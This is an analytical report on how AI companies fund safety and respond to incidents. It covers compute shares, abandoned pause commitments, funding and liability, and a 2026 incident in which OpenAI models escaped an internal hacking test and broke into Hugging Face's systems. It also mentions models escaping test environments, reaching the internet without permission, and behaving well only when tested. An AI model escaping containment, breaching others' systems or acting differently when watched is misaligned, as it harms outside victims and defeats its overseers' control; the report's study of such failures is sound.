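Mass use gave developers little or no feedback about fraud, biological weapons or models that behave well only when they detect a test. Gradual dependence on a chatbot can look like success in an A/B test, because the user keeps coming back. The public also never sees the faults that arise when a developer uses its own model inside the company. Developers have to look for all these hazards deliberately, with experiments, inspections of the model's workings or studies that follow the same users for months.

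## Budgets and promises: what AI companies have spent on safety

AI companies disclose little about how much they spend on experiments to study hazards that users never report, and the leading developers do not publish yearly safety budgets. Writers and speakers sometimes give a single figure for the whole industry, such as 1% or 3% of spending, but nobody outside the companies has the accounts needed to calculate one, so any figure given without its working is a guess.

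Figures for staff are just as patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Definitions of safety work also vary widely. Facebook's 40,000 safety workers mostly protected users from each other, and Kokotajlo would not have counted any of them.

### One week of computing power

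The best figure concerns compute, the processing time on specialised chips that AI developers need for research and for serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how the company divides its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the result, which is that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. The figure relies on staff's best efforts to label their work.

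Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could represent more than 6% of the effort. Anthropic made this point, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. For the same reason, the 6% figure is hard to compare with a 2024 appeal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

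Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If the rest all went to research, 6% of it would be roughly $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The real amount may well be lower, because some of the rest went to free users and the staff's own use of Claude. The estimate also leaves out salaries and assumes that one week in July was typical.

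*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to get better figures. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also made them safer. Much RLHF work would therefore not count as safety research, which would prevent the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues described. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the shares where misreporting carries penalties, such as in their financial accounts.

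### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", its word for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on a huge scale to solve alignment problems, so they needed a great deal of compute.

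The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, and the company was buying chips quickly. It was also unclear whether the team would get the 20% every year or only once, spread over four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply annually:

| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's share if it gets 20 units every year | Team's share if it gets 20 units over four years |
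|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

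Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account, but Leike's public complaint supports it. Under the least generous reading of the promise, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year without breaking it. Customers had no way to check, and the news did not noticeably deter them. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 200 million in August 2024.

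### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a potentially much more expensive promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to stop even if competitors did not. Anthropic now promises to consider a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

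Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors kept advancing. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures in its original plan.

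Critics replied that a promise to stop is useful only when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise as stopping was about to become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had some sympathy for the change but told Time that, without clear lines, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Askell and colleagues' model of cooperation explains Anthropic's reasoning. A company that is careful alone gets the worst payoff, so it prefers to be careful only if its rivals are too. But if every company does this, none has to act first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. The first three have since expressed support for a joint slowdown, but only if well-resourced competitors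 in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. They have not defined what would start or end a pause.

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F. The experts gave lower grades for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, where the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. They recommended, among other things, that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause.

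The grades measure practices and published plans rather than spending. Only five of the companies returned the institute's survey, which included questions about their safety teams. The institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns on these issues and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Still, the index gives some evidence on Amodei's claim that business customers reward safety. Anthropic and Mistral both sell mainly to businesses, but Anthropic came first and Mistral came last, so business customers don't seem to force a high standard on every company that serves them.

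### What Anthropic told investors

A company's share prospectus is a good source for its commercial view of safety, because the company must tell investors both why the business should succeed and what could go wrong. On the cover of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic presents safety as both part of its appeal and a limit on profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

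The trust's power has limits. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust is more a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Later in the filing, Anthropic discloses that it has delayed releases and restricted early access to some models so that its safeguards could keep up with their abilities. Each delay gives competitors time to win customers. Amodei's argument that safety attracts businesses may still be right, because a delay can lose sales this month but protect the company's reputation for years. The two effects can't be compared using the filing's accounts. The accounts don't show what Anthropic spends on safety, because the company calls its compute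 "a single, fungible pool" and plans it as a whole rather than by task.

Safety can also be a political risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic accepted a loss to keep a limit on its product, although the Institute's reviewers still criticised its other military work.

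Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. The prospectus mentions extinction only briefly, and Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The company will let independent evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its central plan is to have AI take over more of the work of building AI, and it warns that it will lose to competitors if this plan fails.

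The tone of a prospectus is weak evidence of how a company will behave, since lawyers write much of it to prevent lawsuits, but its figures are more useful. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could afford to spend far more money on safety. Compute is scarcer. Anthropic reports that demand has usually exceeded its supply, so using more chips for safety would leave fewer for customers or capability research.

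### Who should give up the chips?

Gan's paper models this choice for a developer that initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers can lose. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms top experts at everything.

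At any moment, the risk per month is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a certain capability, *k* is the danger of each further step, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk. If *H* is the risk added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

Safety knowledge grows faster with more compute, but with diminishing returns. Its growth rate is ½ + ½√(*s*/5) times the starting rate, where *s* is safety's percentage share of the compute. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples safety's compute but speeds up the growth of knowledge by only 36%. If the extra compute comes from customers, the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. They lose only 11.5% of the value of their service, because Gan assumes they give up the least valuable uses first.

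Keeping safety at 5% throughout costs customers nothing, while each of the other plans below costs them the same 11.5%. With capability research fixed at 50%, the model gives these results:

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

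Early safety research works better because it reduces all the risk that follows. Customers also lose less from it, because models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. The best plan cuts the total risk *H* roughly in half, from 1.39 to 0.71. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25%, the same plan would again roughly halve *H*, lowering the chance to 14%.

These results follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan takes another judgement from the same example, that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance to 40%, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The conclusion that more safety research would help a lot therefore comes partly from the assumptions. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying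 dangers were the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 98%, and raising safety's share to 14.5% throughout would lower it only to 97%.

Extra compute for safety can come from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends. If all those chips could serve customers at once, the delay would be a large loss, and it would be better to take the extra safety compute from customers now. Otherwise, capability research should give up some compute too.

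The answer also depends on how much compute research uses. If research uses more than about 64%, slowing it slightly causes so little delay that it becomes the better source in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73% includes serving free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

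Gan's regulator can order the company to make the change. A company deciding for itself would weigh lost sales and slower research against its own share of the benefit, which is much smaller than the benefit to humanity. No such regulator exists. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House on monitoring their models, but it does not require them to reserve any compute for safety research.

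### Does outside money replace company money?

Some people who think about where to donate worry that grants for safety research merely save companies money. They reason that a company funds safety work until the next project would cost more than it brings in through sales and avoided scandals. If a charity pays for a project the company would have funded anyway, the company can spend its own money on something else.

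Suppose a company would profit from 100 safety projects and no more. If a charity pays for 20 of them and publishes the results, the company pays for only 80, and the total is still 100. The firms in Tsoy's model similarly cut their own safety training when their provider supplied more. An accident in July 2026 increased companies' commercial interest in safety, and so probably the number of projects they would fund themselves.

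The worry does not apply to work that companies have little reason to fund, such as ambitious approaches to alignment that may take many years, methods of verifying an international treaty, or campaigns for stricter laws. Donations for these replace little or no company money. Safety work inside companies can also still be worthwhile, because employees who care about the worst risks may choose better problems than colleagues who only want good test results.

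The argument assumes that companies know which safety projects are profitable and fund exactly those. OpenAI's experience with sycophancy suggests otherwise, since research had exposed the problem well before the company tested for it. The argument also assumes that outside research substitutes for a company's own, but it can instead make the company's further spending more useful, as it did for Ford and Microsoft. Ford put money into Cornell's military-funded crash research, and Microsoft built a university's fuzzing method into its own programme.

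Even when one company cuts its spending, others may benefit. A published method helps developers that would have spent nothing on safety and so have no budget to cut. If the charity's 20 projects also help three careless companies that would otherwise have done no safety work, the cut at the careful company is only part of the effect. Displacement should be strongest for work that closely resembles a company's current projects, such as testing a chatbot that is about to go on sale. Even then, an outside test can be worth paying for because the company did not choose the result.

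A second version of the argument, about accidents, is a much weaker guide to action. Small public failures alarm voters and governments, who then press for stricter rules, as they did for cars after the scandal over GM and Nader. Some people conclude that funding safety work could even do harm, because preventing these failures may delay the rules. But the failures hurt people, and the laws that follow may be late or bad. The reasoning also fails once AI is capable enough that the first serious failure could be irreversible.

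### Charities and governments

Outside funding is small beside the companies' spending, and funders use the word "safety" in different ways:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | About $40 million, offered in 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025 | Mostly AI safety, with some other causes |
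| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Testing models and research |
| The Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | £15 million in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Grants for alignment research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Testing and standards |

These amounts overlap, so they should not be added up. Coefficient Giving also makes other grants for AI safety, and some of the Alignment Project's growth came from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, may eventually increase this funding substantially. In October 2025, it committed $25 billion to medical research and "AI resilience", but did not specify how much would go to each, or when. Much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the money available for protection against AI would depend on how well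 OpenAI does.

Campaigns for stricter laws are the clearest example of work that companies will not simply fund themselves, but donors to these campaigns face well-funded opposition. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

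Research money goes furthest when it does not have to buy frontier compute. The UK institute's yearly budget would have covered about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The same sum can employ several hundred researchers, who can study small models, design tests and, if the companies give them access, examine the companies' models.

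## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: an accident outside the consumer market

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only OpenAI staff could use was mainly responsible. The models obtained a limited amount of private data.

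The incident is hard to explain on the view that customers teach companies to make a technology safe. Nobody could buy the research model, so no customer could have complained about it. Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so ChatGPT users would not have noticed anything.

The victims did not always know whom to blame either. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Other victims waited much longer to find out. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a wider review of cases in which OpenAI's models might have bypassed other organisations' security or left unwanted posts on their websites. That review was still under way in late September. A company's reputation is at little risk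 from harm that the victims learn about only if the company tells them.

### Safeguards that stopped where the customers did

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce attempts to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

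OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That does not explain the missing monitors, which can watch a model without lowering its score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

This fits the shaping claim fairly well. Years of selling chatbots had produced protections that worked, and OpenAI applied them most thoroughly to the models its customers used. As with the flattering update to GPT-4o, the company failed to act on something it already knew.

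### The warnings

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the accident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said no extra safeguards followed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the article. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary, adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

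In its own account, published a month before the article, OpenAI does not mention such emails but admits a related failure. One team noticed in late May that a model had reached the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) likewise found that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

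A large organisation can easily lose track of a warning. The emails are more damaging because they suggest that executives received one and put the release date first. If the Times's account is right, commercial pressure helped to cause the accident. OpenAI was hurrying tests meant to decide which safeguards a model would need before release, so work intended to protect the public from the company's products harmed an outside party.

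### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on the newest models it planned to release for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. New software monitors the riskiest work and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the software adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI says it will not pass on to customers. If that work made up a quarter of the company's computing, the total computing cost would rise by 5%.

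The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the text dated from 2023.

The accident was only one of the causes of these measures. On 7 August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI might therefore have taken some of these measures without the accident, and they were partly what it needed to sell Astra. By 10 September, it was offering banks a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, it announced that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

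Most of this was safety work rather than safety research, because OpenAI extended its existing monitoring and built stronger barriers around its tests. OpenAI also did some research. It studied why the models behaved as they did, published a technical report, and is developing training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings. A donor who paid for more monitoring of this kind might now only save OpenAI money, in line with the displacement argument.

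### Who pressed for what

The first demands on OpenAI came from the victim and the rest of the industry. Hugging Face wanted complete records of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Executives at other AI companies also called for details, and OpenAI promised a public report, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report on 26 August.

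Officials had little legal power over OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. But hacking laws generally require intent, and the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI might not have meant to attack anyone.

OpenAI also did not have to tell the public. The California and New York laws on AI accidents require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that an earlier version would have covered this incident, and that OpenAI and others had lobbied to weaken it.

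Political pressure was also mixed. The White House accord of September dealt with monitoring, but President Trump said he would not slow AI down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports Trump's view alongside that of critics who think the money at stake will always favour speed.

Employees pressed harder, at some personal risk. In September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused them of acting irresponsibly. Days later, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter disputing the allegations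 against them, and OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Even so, the dismissals may make their colleagues more reluctant to record bad test results.

Investors mostly asked for things other than safety. OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, attributes investors' hesitation to doubts about growth at a company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during the year. Faster releases, unlike two-week pauses, would ease those doubts.

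OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 looks like an exception, but safety was at most one of several reasons for it. On 11 September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given everything that was happening with safety. Investors' fears may have influenced him, but he also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to hurry. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, before the accident, when markets were unsettled and SpaceX's shares had tumbled after their debut.

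### Did customers leave?

The accident had little visible effect on OpenAI's revenue in the first two months. Its finance chief said annualised revenue grew 20% from June to July, and business revenue 32% (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Those figures cover only ten days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. But revenue for July to September was about 50% higher than in the previous three months, and by then the accident was well known to people who followed the industry.

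OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Insiders mainly blamed the disappointing debut of its new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026) also blames the debut in the headline *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

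But GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so it cannot explain what happened in October. Growth stalled at about the time the Times reported the ignored warnings, and some customers may have reacted to that. Other possible explanations are stronger competition from Anthropic and Google, and the gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra. If that gap was the cause, OpenAI lost sales by being careful after the accident.

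Anthropic's success makes it unlikely that customers were leaving unsafe developers in general. It had disclosed escapes of its own, yet it took in about $17 billion from July to September, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, and raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Some of its new customers may have thought it safer because its escapes seemed less serious, but the sales figures don't distinguish that motive from a preference for its models.

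Banks would be the most likely to object, because they must protect confidential information and satisfy regulators. A week after the news, PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) urged banks to pay attention to the revived debate over open models, which they can download and run on their own machines. But Morgan Stanley helped develop the version of ChatGPT for financial firms that OpenAI launched in September. Any worries the bank had about the accident did not end the partnership.

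Customers complained loudly about GPT-6.2. One early tester called it almost unusable for very complex tasks, and Altman admitted on the day of release that OpenAI had much work to do on making its models easier to use. ChatGPT still passed 100 million paying users in early December. Users could judge for themselves whether a model was annoying, but they could not judge how closely OpenAI monitored a test.

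Some companies saw an opportunity in the incident. Perrigo (2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*) describes an alliance of dozens of firms, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open tools for defending computer systems. Many of these firms had just urged the US government not to ban open models. The market responded similarly after the Mirai attacks, paying more readily to protect victims than to prevent the attacks.

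### Two readings

An optimist can argue that the market worked once the danger was visible. Within a month, OpenAI announced a training pause and a 20% increase in computing spending for its riskiest work, though no law required either. It had sound business reasons to act, because the models had also broken into its own research systems and it would struggle to sell Astra if people thought it had lost control of its models. This is close to Aschenbrenner's prediction that public alarm would push developers to invest in alignment, whether or not buyers cared.

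A sceptic would say the response came only after harm, and mostly because of people outside the market. Hugging Face, reporters and OpenAI's own staff made specific demands about safety, while customers kept buying and investors worried about growth. Before the accident, commercial incentives favoured keeping to the schedule, although monitoring the test would have cost little compared with the accident.

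The order of events favours the sceptic, at least on prevention. The optimist better explains the speed of the repair, since a company with no business to protect might have argued for months. But the repair depended on luck. The damage was limited, Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI chose to admit its part. If the models had broken into a hospital that never found out, OpenAI might have faced no public pressure.

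### Models that stay inside the company

Accidents like this may become more common if developers keep their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be sold safely, and staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that developed them. Others want to stop training new models. Some employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

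OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed one recent model's training so that it could improve security.

Restricting a model to a company's own employees protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it also removes the users who would find its faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million sessions. A billion users with five sessions a week each would encounter it 500 times a week, whereas 5,000 employees with 400 sessions a week each would encounter it about once every five weeks. Employees are better at recognising a fault, and their employer can record everything the model does. But employees also give the model longer tasks and more access, so it can do more damage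 before anyone encounters the fault a second time.

Internal deployment also weakens the financial incentive to invest in alignment. In Aschenbrenner's argument, a developer makes that investment because it can't otherwise earn anything from its model. Suppose a developer could earn $10 billion by selling access to a model or gain $7 billion by having the model speed up its research, but has too few chips to do both. If alignment problems block the sale, the company can use the chips for research instead and lose only $3 billion. It can still sell drugs, designs or smaller models that the secret model helped to create, and buyers couldn't tell how safely the company had made them.

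The main protection would then be the company's own rules. Booth reports that no laws govern the security of internal deployments. An OpenAI employee told him that models had broken out of their test environments before, and that nobody could fix every security hole a creative AI might find. Anthropic learned of one escape when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

### Strict liability

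The law could penalise such accidents if customers will not. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay for the damage to Hugging Face however careful it had been, and it would apply equally to models that nobody can buy.

In this case, a negligence claim might succeed anyway. Marcus expects the reported warnings to become "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. But a company that fears such evidence may discourage its staff from writing warnings. Under strict liability, it owes the same compensation whether or not warning emails exist, so it has more reason to read them and act.

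Compensation for small accidents would not improve safety much by itself. If Hugging Face's demand for $100 million fairly measures the harm, OpenAI earns enough to cover it in less than 18 hours. The accident matters mainly as a sign that a much worse one is possible. The main objection to strict liability applies to an accident of that kind, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion causes two break-ins a year, each doing $100 million of damage to other people, and also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Monitoring would cost $400 million a year and reduce both risks by three-quarters.

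| Who bears the harm | Expected yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly saving from monitoring | Is monitoring worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1.2 billion | $900 million | Yes |
| The developer, with no liability | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| The developer, under strict liability | $400 million | $300 million | No |
| The developer, if it must insure against $500 billion of harm | $700 million | $525 million | Yes |

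Strict liability fails in the example because the developer ignores the four-fifths of the disaster's cost that it could never pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a small accident reveals a risk of an uninsurable disaster, courts should add punitive damages for that risk, so that the company pays while it still can. This would be difficult because a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

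Having to pay automatically for accidents also gives a company a reason to hide them. Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until OpenAI admitted its involvement. Strict liability would therefore work better with a duty to report accidents well below the current thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to carry insurance against harm to others when they train or run their most capable models. Developers would then pay for the risk in advance through their premiums, and victims could collect even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could offer discounts for monitoring, much as fire insurers once favoured tested electrical fittings. The law would have to cover models in internal use, because a policy that began at release would not have covered this accident.

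The main objection is that insurers don't know what to charge. They have decades of records on fires, but hardly any on models that escape from tests. In the example, if an insurer put the chance of disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would charge $250 million. Monitoring would then save the developer only about $188 million, so the developer would not buy it. OpenAI itself underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and an insurer with less access could hardly have judged it better. Some insurers would rather not price the risk at all, and in late 2025 several large ones asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

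The market is also unlikely to provide anywhere near $500 billion of cover. Nuclear power is the usual precedent. American law has required reactor operators to carry private insurance since 1957, and they now also share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Together these provide about $16 billion, after which the operators' liability ends and Congress has to decide what to do. A pool of that size would pay for many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but for less than 2% of the disaster in the example.
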